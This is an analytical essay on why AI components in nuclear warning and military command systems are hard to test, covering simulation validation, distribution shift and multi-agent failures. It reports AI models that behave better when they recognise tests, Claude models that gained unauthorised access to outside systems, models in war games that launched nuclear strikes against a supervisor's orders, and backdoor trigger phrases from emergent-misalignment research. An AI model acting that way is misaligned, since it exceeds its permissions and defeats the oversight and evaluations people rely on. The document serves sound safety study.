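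An exercise can show that a crew misreads a display or that two headquarters follow incompatible checklists. To make exercises more realistic, the Eastport group recommended feeding simulated attacks into the deployed system. This would test the real equipment in its real configuration, and it is a good idea for interceptors that need a human's permission to fire. But a more realistic exercise can also do more harm if somebody mistakes it for an attack. Using this method on a warning system recreates the conditions of November 1979, when a simulated attack reached NORAD's live displays.

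Simulation can cover attacks that would be too expensive or provocative to stage, and SDI's managers had great faith in it. They planned a network of simulators called the National Test Bed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the network was also expected to answer critics who said that nobody could test the system.

The Eastport group distinguished verifying a simulator, which means checking that its code is correct and does what its designers specified, from validating it, which means checking that it corresponds to the real thing. A simulator might calculate the path of every decoy perfectly and still be useless because the enemy's decoys look different from the simulated ones. The group wanted different teams to build several simulators, so that each could be checked against the others, but it also wanted them all to use the same models, so that the same inputs would give similar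 results. Agreement between the simulators would then be good evidence that their code was correct, but hardly any evidence that the shared models were true.

Validation needs measurements from outside the simulator. The Office of Technology Assessment could not see where engineers would get them for a mass launch of enemy missiles, the effects of nuclear explosions on the sensors, or the enemy's choice of countermeasures.

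### What could anyone check a simulated crisis against?

A simulation of a nuclear crisis has to include even more than a simulation of a missile battle, because it must represent people deciding whether to fight. Some parts are easy to check. Satellites have recorded many real launches, so engineers know what a rocket motor looks like from orbit. They can measure communication links in peacetime, but for the effects of high-altitude nuclear explosions they still depend on American and Soviet tests that ended in 1962. Exercises and a few false alarms, such as those at NORAD, provide some evidence of how warning crews behave.

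The evidence on how national leaders behave in serious crises comes from only a handful of cases, none of which ended in a nuclear exchange. A model with a dozen adjustable settings can reproduce half a dozen past crises exactly and still be quite wrong about the next one. None of those crises involved leaders whose briefings came partly from language models. War games played by AI models can produce any number of new crises, but somebody would have to validate those simulations too.

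This is the best support for Shanahan's statement that no current model captures the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. Adding detail to the models would not solve the problem, because each new detail about human behaviour needs its own evidence. Shanahan still wants governments to map how AI in neighbouring systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous.

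Even a crude simulation of a crisis can help find problems. If it shows two systems making each other's errors worse, engineers can check whether the real software does the same. But if it shows nothing wrong, that result is only as trustworthy as the simulation's model of the crisis.

### The example of nuclear warheads

Defenders of simulation have one impressive example in nuclear warheads. The United States last exploded one in September 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and its weapons laboratories have since certified the warheads without exploding any. If simulation can replace testing for a thermonuclear weapon, perhaps it can do so for a command system.

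Each year the laboratories take apart a sample of warheads and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of age. They test the electronics and detonators, and study how plutonium behaves when high explosives compress it, in experiments that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They use computer programs to predict how the weapon would perform, and validate the programs by checking whether they reproduce measurements from old nuclear tests.

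The prediction does not have to be exact. Scientists compare the margin, M, by which a critical quantity exceeds the required minimum, with the uncertainty, U, in their estimate. Suppose the first stage of a warhead must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, and the programs predict 8 units, give or take 1.5. Then M = 3, U = 1.5 and M/U = 2, so the weapon would still work even if the prediction were fairly far off. If ageing reduced the prediction to 6 units, M/U would fall below 1 and the laboratory would have to act.

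This method works because the old tests measured the same designs, or closely related ones, and because the physics has not changed since 1992. Plutonium ages slowly, and a laboratory can measure how far the ageing has gone. The warhead also behaves the same way whether or not an opponent has studied it. Confidence falls as a design moves away from the tested ones, so the laboratories are cautious about making changes. The confidence is well founded, but nobody has checked the final prediction by exploding a certified warhead.

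A crisis has no comparable archive, and no known minimum from which to calculate a margin. An opponent's doctrine, leaders and equipment may all differ from those in the last crisis, and knowing about the new system may change how the opponent acts. Shanahan expects AI to be very useful in designing warheads and keeping them safe, but worries far more about AI in the information that reaches leaders. These views are consistent because warhead designers can check an AI's answers against measurements. Golden Dome's engineers could do the same for rocket motors and much of the sensor physics, but they have no such measurements of how the command software, its operators and an enemy would behave together in a war.

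## What changes when a component is learned from data?

Engineers who simulate a nuclear war lack measurements to check the simulation against. This lack matters more for a learned component, because its developers need such measurements to build it as well as to check it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams on testing AI during development, describes the wider difficulties and concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

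The standard testing methods work on an AI program that follows hand-written rules, which is "just software" to a tester, but they run into trouble with machine learning.

### Why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible

Testers can't try every configuration of ordinary software either, so they have always tested a small sample and generalised from it. The Department of Defense guidebook gives five reasons why learned components make generalising from a sample harder to justify.

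Outputs are unpredictable in practice. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a tester who asks it once to summarise an intelligence report may see "launchers have left the base" and miss that the same request can also produce "launchers may have left the base".

Small changes in the input can also change the answer. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of a million pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight. It adds up the results and reports a missile launcher if the total is above zero. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.001 can move the total by

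1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10.

Nobody would see the difference, but a picture that scored −9 could now score +1. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but tiny changes can add up in much the same way.

Many learned models are opaque. An engineer who reads the rule "treat anything faster than 1,500 metres a second as a missile" knows to test objects just above and just below that speed. A network doing the same job also has a boundary, but nobody can find it by reading the network, so the tester doesn't know which cases to concentrate on.

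A learned component is harder to test partly because it has so many parameters. A formula for a missile's range might have three, each representing something such as air resistance, and an engineer can vary them one at a time. A vision model may have hundreds of millions, most of which mean nothing on their own. With 100 million parameters, even testing every pair would take about five quadrillion tests.

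Finally, the output depends on the training data in complicated ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink. Doctors had drawn surgical markings around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was an excellent clue in the training pictures but would be useless for a patient no doctor had examined yet.

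Developers also change these systems quickly. A programmer who corrects one line of code can often work out what else the correction affects, but retraining a network may change all of its parameters at once. The guidebook left the new difficulties of testing generative AI to later releases, but the agents that the Pentagon is now deploying in large numbers are based on language models, which are a form of generative AI.

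### Distribution shift

Distribution shift, the difference between the data used in development and the data received in service, would be very large for a missile-warning classifier. Its developers could use satellite recordings of test launches and of harmless events such as sunlight on clouds, along with simulated attacks. They could not use recordings of a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, were carried out by aircraft before warning satellites existed.

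Test launches are poor substitutes. They usually involve one missile, or a few, from a known site in peacetime. Suppose the classifier is right about 99.9 per cent of such ordinary scenes, but only 60 per cent of scenes with hundreds of launches, smoke and nuclear flashes. If one test scene in 1,000 is of the difficult kind, the classifier's overall score is

0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.60 ≈ 99.9 per cent.

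If nine scenes out of ten are difficult, as they might be in a war, the score is

0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.60 ≈ 64 per cent.

The classifier is the same in both cases, and only the mix of scenes has changed. Testers could correct for the mix if they knew the 60 per cent figure, but to measure it they would need realistic examples of the difficult scenes.

The mix can mislead people in peacetime too. Suppose half the test scenes are attacks, and the classifier detects 99 per cent of the attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other scenes. In the test, 99.9 per cent of its alarms are correct. In service, perhaps one scene in a million is an attack. The share of correct alarms is then

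(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

A classifier that used its test accuracy as the certainty of each alarm would report an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, as the Thule radar did when the Moon rose, and 999 out of 1,000 such alarms would be false. Once somebody notices this error, correcting it requires only an estimate of how rare attacks are.

Synthetic data can also teach a classifier to recognise the simulator rather than the attack. If all the large attacks in the training data come from a simulator and all the harmless scenes come from real satellites, the easiest way to tell them apart may be a quirk of the simulator, such as noise that is slightly too regular. The classifier could then score perfectly on test data from the same sources and still miss a real attack, which would lack that quirk. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating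 harmless scenes as well and including real launches among the attacks. They still have to guess what a war would look like, and errors in that guess will carry over to the classifier.

### Models that score alike and behave differently

Even without a misleading clue such as ink, training data may leave several solutions open. Suppose that every launch in the data was both bright and fast, and that nothing else was either. Write 1 for bright or fast and 0 for neither, and let the classifier calculate

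score = a × brightness + b × speed.

Any weights a (for brightness) and b (for speed) that add up to 1 will fit the data perfectly. One version of the detector may use only brightness (a = 1, b = 0) and another only speed (a = 0, b = 1). More test data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If an enemy then builds a missile with a dim motor, only the version that uses speed will detect it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data similar to their training data.

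D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would have been about 11 points apart. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

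They also trained ten classifiers to detect eye disease, again changing only the random numbers. The results varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A warning classifier might have a similar problem when its owner launches a new type of satellite.

Larger models help, but unevenly. In the same study, a larger classifier with more training data scored 46 per cent on pictures with drastically altered contrast, compared with 9 per cent for the smaller one. Its copies were more consistent than the smaller model's on pixelated pictures but less consistent on the contrast test. Miller and colleagues (2021) later compared a wide range of models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found that those with better ordinary scores usually did better on new kinds of data too, though not on every kind. Ordinary scores are therefore useful for choosing between a good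 model and a poor one, but much less useful for choosing among 50 models with almost the same score.

Underspecification can also help testers. Pairs of the smaller classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures, but on 51 per cent of pictures showing objects in unusual positions and settings. Developers can therefore train several copies and look for scenes on which the copies disagree, even if they do not know the right answers. This method will not reveal a mistake that all the copies share.

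### Traits that nobody trained for

With an image classifier, testers at least know which task to test. Language models do many tasks, and training on one can change how a model behaves on the others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises with sample answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the new model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

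In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and hardly ever otherwise.

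A tester can easily catch the basic version with the right questions. If 20 per cent of the model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 20 has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one misaligned answer. But a team buying a programming assistant might test only its programming. The version with the trigger phrase is much harder to catch, because a tester could ask thousands of well-chosen questions and find nothing if none of them contained the phrase.

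Researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, according to the survey of earlier work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). It appears in several families of models, and a very small adjustment to a network can cause it. Affected models may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a safety test of only such requests could miss the problem.

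The effect is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it was broad but uneven: some questions produced much worse answers than others. Measurements of the network's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict the scores on particular questions afterwards. If this holds up in other models, testers could use such measurements to choose their questions, though they would need access to the network's internals.

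### Models that recognise a test

Testing also gives misleading results if a system behaves well because it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that the more aware models were of being in a test, the fewer covert actions they took. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because tests have a recognisable style and models learn from texts that include descriptions of tests.

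The effect on the statistics of rare failures is simple. Suppose a system recognises a fraction r of its tests and never fails in those. Then T years of testing contain only (1 − r)T years of useful evidence, and the highest failure rate compatible with a clean run rises from 3/T to

3 / ((1 − r)T).

If r is 0.9, the 300 failure-free years that the warning system needed count as only 30. Testers cannot correct for this unless they know r, and even developers are unsure of its value. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic writes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its argument.

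The false alarms at NORAD gave armed forces good reason to mark exercise data clearly, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. But those marks would also allow a language model to distinguish the exercise from a crisis. Removing them would improve the test of the model but make the exercise more dangerous.

A model can also be misinformed about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A set-up mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

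### How well can developers rule out misalignment?

A developer knows more about its model than any customer does, so its safety argument is a good guide to what is now possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It argues that the models probably do not have strong hidden abilities, and that the misbehaviour the company knows about would do little harm. It also argues that severe misbehaviour in all situations would probably have shown up in the company's assessments, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misbehaviour that appears only in some situations. The company rated the overall risk as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

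METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

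The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

An argument that relies on a model's limited capability gets weaker as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities needed for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

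Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks the whole field lacks settled methods for measuring whether models might undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An armed force that buys a model will usually know less about its training than the developer does. A military test office is therefore unlikely to be able to rule out misalignment when Anthropic could not.

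### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues examine what happens to established military test methods when the system is an agent built on such a model. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They counted a practice only if it was a distinct activity whose description showed what it examined, at what stage and against what standard. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each method, they worked out what had to be true of a system for the test result to be informative, and arrived at eight assumptions.

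| What testers assume | How an agentic system weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | The agent devises new sequences of actions, and two that look alike may have very different effects |
| They can specify the inputs beforehand | The agent chooses its own sources, and text that it retrieves may act as an instruction |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The set can grow after certification |
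| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and a sensible change can look the same as a misunderstanding |
| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | One agent's free-form output becomes another's input, so nobody can specify the interface fully |
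| A person can supervise the system | The system is opaque, changes over time and may leave the operator too little time to intervene |

Repeated trials of a learned agent can diverge even if it usually makes the same choice at each step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step there is a 95 per cent chance that it will make the same choice in two runs with the same history. The chance that both runs follow the same path to the end is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Testers can still run the agent many times and measure the spread of results, but they learn little from one successful run.

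In one of the study's command scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. It combines reports from radars, aircraft, submarine sensors and allies, and decides which of these sources to query when it finds a gap in the picture. If testers jam a radar to see how well the agent copes, it may respond by querying different sensors. The agent's inputs then change along with the test conditions, and the testers cannot easily tell which change caused the result.

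The agent also carries its picture from one watch to the next, without marking which parts are observations and which are its inferences. If it inferred on Monday that a faint contact was a missile submarine, the officers on duty on Thursday might mistake that for a sensor report. The software version has not changed, so no rule requires a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the old test results valid but would also remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted.

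Richard and colleagues locate the fault in the reasoning that connects a test to a decision. Test results remain true of the system that the testers ran, but the testers lack a good argument that the fielded system will behave the same way. A programme can therefore complete every required test and still have little basis for confidence in the fielded system.

The study's main limitation is that it infers these problems from the properties of agentic systems. Richard and colleagues ran no operational tests of their own, so they cannot say how often or how badly a fielded agent would depart from its test results. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have filled some of the gaps, and that public documents describe formal procedures better than the informal skills of experienced testers. They identify the assumption about human supervision but do not assess ways to meet it. The table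 is best read as a list of possible problems to check for, since an agent with no lasting memory, a fixed set of tools and a narrow task would avoid several of them.

### What testers can do with software but not with people

In some ways a learned component is much easier to test than the person whose work it takes over. A classifier that needs a hundredth of a second per scene can process 8.64 million scenes in a day, far more than any watch officer could be tested on. If it makes no mistakes, the 3/T rule, with T counted in scenes instead of years, gives an upper bound on its error rate of about one in 2.9 million for scenes of that kind.

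Engineers can also freeze a network and test it again. If they save the network, the input and the random numbers, they can usually reproduce a mistake, fix it and rerun the same scenes to see what else has changed. NORAD's engineers could not do this in 1980, when they were unable to make the suspect chip fail again, and nobody can restore a tired officer to the state he was in at 2:25 a.m. But Richard and colleagues cite evidence that large language models' answers can vary even under settings that users expect to give identical results.

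People also have most of the defects listed in the guidebook. Their reasoning is partly hidden, they learned their jobs in peacetime, they know when they are in an exercise, and two officers with the same training may react differently to something new. It would be unreasonable to reject a classifier for failing a standard that no crew has met. Software compares less well with people when many posts use the same network, because its flaws then cause errors at all of them.

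Defenders of learned components can add that much of the evidence against them is old. D'Amour and colleagues tested image classifiers that are now far behind the best models. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do, although it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. More capable models probably make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations. But METR's reviewers accepted that the risk from misalignment was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Greater capability removes that reason for trusting a model, even if it also makes the model more reliable.

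Mass testing and freezing help most with a classifier that has one narrow task, and much less with an agent that must remember and adapt to be useful. Even a frozen classifier eventually becomes unsuitable as opponents build new missiles. Its owners will then have to choose between the old network with a long test record and a retrained one with a short record.

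## What happens when learned components interact with each other and with an opponent?

Whichever network an armed force keeps, its output will go to other components, and more and more of those are learned too. Suppose testers give a strike-planning agent 1,000 intelligence briefs written by officers, and 99 per cent of its plans are sound. In service, a reconnaissance agent writes the briefs. If 30 per cent of them take a form that the officers never used, and the planner handles only 80 per cent of those correctly, its accuracy falls to

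0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 93 per cent.

This is distribution shift that comes from inside the system. An update to the reconnaissance agent can change the planner's accuracy again, even though the planner itself is unchanged.

When engineers connect two ordinary programs, they specify what data may pass between them, such as an altitude between 0 and 30,000 metres, and test each program against that specification. Agents often exchange free-form text instead, so Richard and colleagues doubt that testing each component separately is enough to test the whole system.

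### Four ways for sound parts to fail together

In one of their scenarios, a planning system has a coordinating agent that assigns work to separate agents for supply, strikes and reconnaissance, then merges the results. Suppose a headquarters uses this system to protect shipping in a strait, and the rival across the water has nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. Each agent has passed its own tests.

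The system may do something that nobody can trace to a single agent. The strike agent ranks targets higher when they have been photographed recently and have fuel and ammunition nearby. The supply agent moves stocks towards the most likely operations, and the reconnaissance agent takes more photographs wherever operations look likely. Each behaviour is sensible, but together they form a feedback loop. A few chance photographs of the rival's missile bases lead the strike agent to rank them slightly higher, so the other agents move supplies closer and take more photographs, which raises the ranking again. After a week the headquarters has arranged its forces as if to destroy the rival's nuclear missiles, although no person or agent has decided to do so.

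Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt measured a simpler case. An attacker who combined two AI models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, while attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that safety test results for single models do not carry over to combinations, but it involved a deliberate attacker, so it does not measure how often combinations fail by accident.

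Agents' outputs can also be valid individually but contradict each other. The supply plan may keep the tanker aircraft on the ground until Tuesday, while the strike plan needs them in the air on Monday. Each agent would pass a separate test, because the conflict appears only when the plans are compared. A simple program can catch it if both plans list aircraft and dates, but this is much harder if the strike plan merely assumes "normal tanker support". Staff officers used to notice such conflicts while coordinating with each other, and Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when the coordinating agent takes over that work.

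An error may become more convincing as agents pass it on. Suppose the reconnaissance agent reports, with low confidence, a possible launcher under netting at site 4. The coordinating agent shortens this to "launcher at site 4", the strike agent writes an option for hitting it, and the supply agent stocks the right missiles. The commander now has three documents that mention the launcher, all based on one report. If the chance of a launcher was 10 per cent beforehand, and a report is four times as likely when a launcher is there as when none is, that one report raises the chance to 31 per cent. Three independent reports would raise it to 88 per cent, and the commander may well feel that sure after reading the three documents.

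*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In a team arranged as a chain, the later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another team, whose agents criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Each is a single case, but the second shows that adding critics doesn't always help.

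The two teams also connected their agents differently, which can matter as much as the agents themselves. In the strait, a supply agent that reads only the strike plan cannot discover that the launcher was doubtful. If it also reads the original report, it can object. Four agents have 12 possible one-way links, so the same four agents can be connected in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the choice of software framework connecting the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

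### How often do teams of agents fail?

The best-known study of failures in teams of LLM agents is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 200 records of teams built with seven software frameworks, had experts annotate them, and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 42 per cent of the failures came from the design of the system, such as poorly specified roles. About 37 per cent came from misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's information, and 21 per cent came from poor checking of the result.

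Better instructions and a different arrangement of agents raised one team's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25 to 41 per cent, but most attempts still failed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the researchers later enlarged the collection to 1,642 records, using a language model for the labelling.

The exact figures are out of date, because the published version covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and today's models would avoid many of those mistakes. The percentages are also shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often a military system would fail. The categories are less dated, because a stronger model can still receive a badly defined role or a message that leaves out the doubts. Coalitions need additional categories, however. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents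 that serve different owners and keep their information private, as allies' agents would. Some of its failure types have no equivalent in the earlier list, such as a team never discovering that one member had a useful capability.

Finding the cause of a failure is difficult too. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a suite for testing teams of agents, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that AI models used as judges may disagree about what went wrong even when given the same material. Engineers may then repair the wrong agent.

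Even a simple comparison between two arrangements can mislead. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two ways for agents to warn each other about failed attempts. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks with each method, and again with no warnings. All the versions should have scored about the same on the first attempt, because there were no failures to warn about yet, but one beat another by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the same version was 3 points behind.

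Kaliyev and Maryanskyy combined the two runs and concluded that they could not rule out a chance gap of about 12 points between the two most closely matched versions. Seven of ten gains that other researchers had reported for coordination methods were smaller than that. Richard and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a test of the assembled system may be too weak to detect what it is meant to find. The warning is sound, but the count of seven is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ten studies used other models and tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call their comparison illustrative, and chance differences almost vanished in their own small trial on airline bookings.

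More repetition is the obvious remedy, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that detecting a true gain of 5 points would take about 1,000 tasks with each method, and the public set has 114. The variation also depends on how much freedom the agents have. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports two sessions with identical teams of programming agents. With one configuration, the teams sent 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. When the task required a fixed order of work, the sessions agreed closely. A headquarters that wants repeatable test results therefore has a reason to fix the order of work, though it would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from the agents.

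All these agents were supposed to be on the same side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination between agents with the same goal from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they serve. It also warns that a group may acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members has. The planning agents in the strait illustrate this, since the group behaves as if it wanted a first strike. The report draws on experiments, past events and reasoning, so it is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

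### Two alert systems as one

The rival across the strait cannot read the planning agents' messages. It sees only fuel, aircraft and cameras moving towards its nuclear missiles, so it disperses the launchers to protect them. The reconnaissance agent detects the movement and assigns more cameras.

Paul Bracken, a Yale scholar of strategy, described this kind of loop in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), long before either superpower could have used learned components. The United States and the Soviet Union had each built sensors to watch the other's forces, so each could detect an alert on the other side almost at once. The alert's meaning was ambiguous, however, because a precaution against attack looks much like preparation for one. Prudent commanders would respond with precautions of their own, which the first side would then detect. In a crisis, the two warning systems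 could therefore act as one tightly coupled system, even though they were not physically connected.

Bracken's best-known example is from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis. American commanders received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving towards the Mediterranean. Together they looked like the start of a Soviet offensive. The aircraft over Turkey turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president home, mechanical trouble had forced the bomber down, and the fleet was on a routine exercise.

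A little algebra shows why neither side can test for this alone. Suppose side A answers each unit of extra readiness that it sees on side B with a units of its own, and B answers each of A's with b units. If a flock of swans causes A to raise its readiness by one unit, B adds b, A adds a further ab, and so on. A's total is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab), if ab is less than 1.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, A's readiness rises by about 3.6 units and then stops. If B installs faster, more sensitive software that raises b to 1.3, ab becomes 1.04 and each round is larger than the last. A's testers could have measured a exactly and still not know that the pair had become unstable, because the change was in B.

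Real alerts have so far escalated less than this. In October 1962 the US strategic bomber and missile forces went to the highest alert in their history, and Soviet long-range forces do not seem to have matched it. People on both sides had time to hold back. Bracken describes a mechanism but gives no probability, and his critics can fairly say that the full spiral has never happened with nuclear forces. The spiral would be more likely if software shortened each round from hours to seconds, since b could then rise without anyone choosing to raise it.

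### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems with conflicting aims already interact at high speed in financial markets, which keep excellent records. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the "flash crash". Prices had already been falling because of worries about European debt when the crash began in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies.

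| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs had bought some of the contracts, sell them again; the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | These traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but increase their holdings by only about 200 |
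| 14:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High volume normally means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of this volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program responded by selling faster. If each contract changes hands m times within a minute, selling one contract creates m trades, and the program then sells another 0.09m contracts. Each round of selling is larger than the last if m exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. In this simplified model, whether selling escalates depends on the other traders, so the fund could not have found the problem by testing its program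 alone.

The effects spread to individual shares as other automated systems withdrew. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The fund's program and the exchange's safeguard had both done what their instructions required, so the crash is a good measured example of machines amplifying each other.

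In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but the regulators' report does not mention him, even though they spent almost five months working on detailed records. Military investigators looking for an opponent's interference would usually have only one side's records.

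A failure of this kind would be harder to stop in war than in a market, but it would probably develop more slowly. An exchange can pause every participant at once, and it cancelled the most absurd trades after the crash, but no neutral body can pause two armed forces, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Low prices also attract buyers, which helps to stop a fall, while no similar correction follows when a rival raises its alert level. However, a selling program needs no permission for its next order, whereas raising the readiness of nuclear forces normally takes people, orders and time. The crash is therefore strong evidence that interaction between automated systems can produce a failure within minutes, but weak evidence of how likely one is between two headquarters that still require human decisions.

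### War games with machines

War games are the closest thing to an experiment on such headquarters. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which forces with many autonomous systems confronted each other in East Asia. The machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, a setting that a tester might have treated as fixed. People played the game and no real AI controlled the forces, so the game is evidence about how experts expect machines to behave.

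Language models made it possible to replace the players. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight imaginary nations choose among actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. One model controlled all eight nations in each game, and a separate model described the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, showed initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally produced a violent or nuclear outlier, sometimes suddenly. Fujimoto and Benz add that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models in 2025. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's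 orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. The models in both studies are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed contest, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model met each rival in six different crises and played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see, where 450 meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

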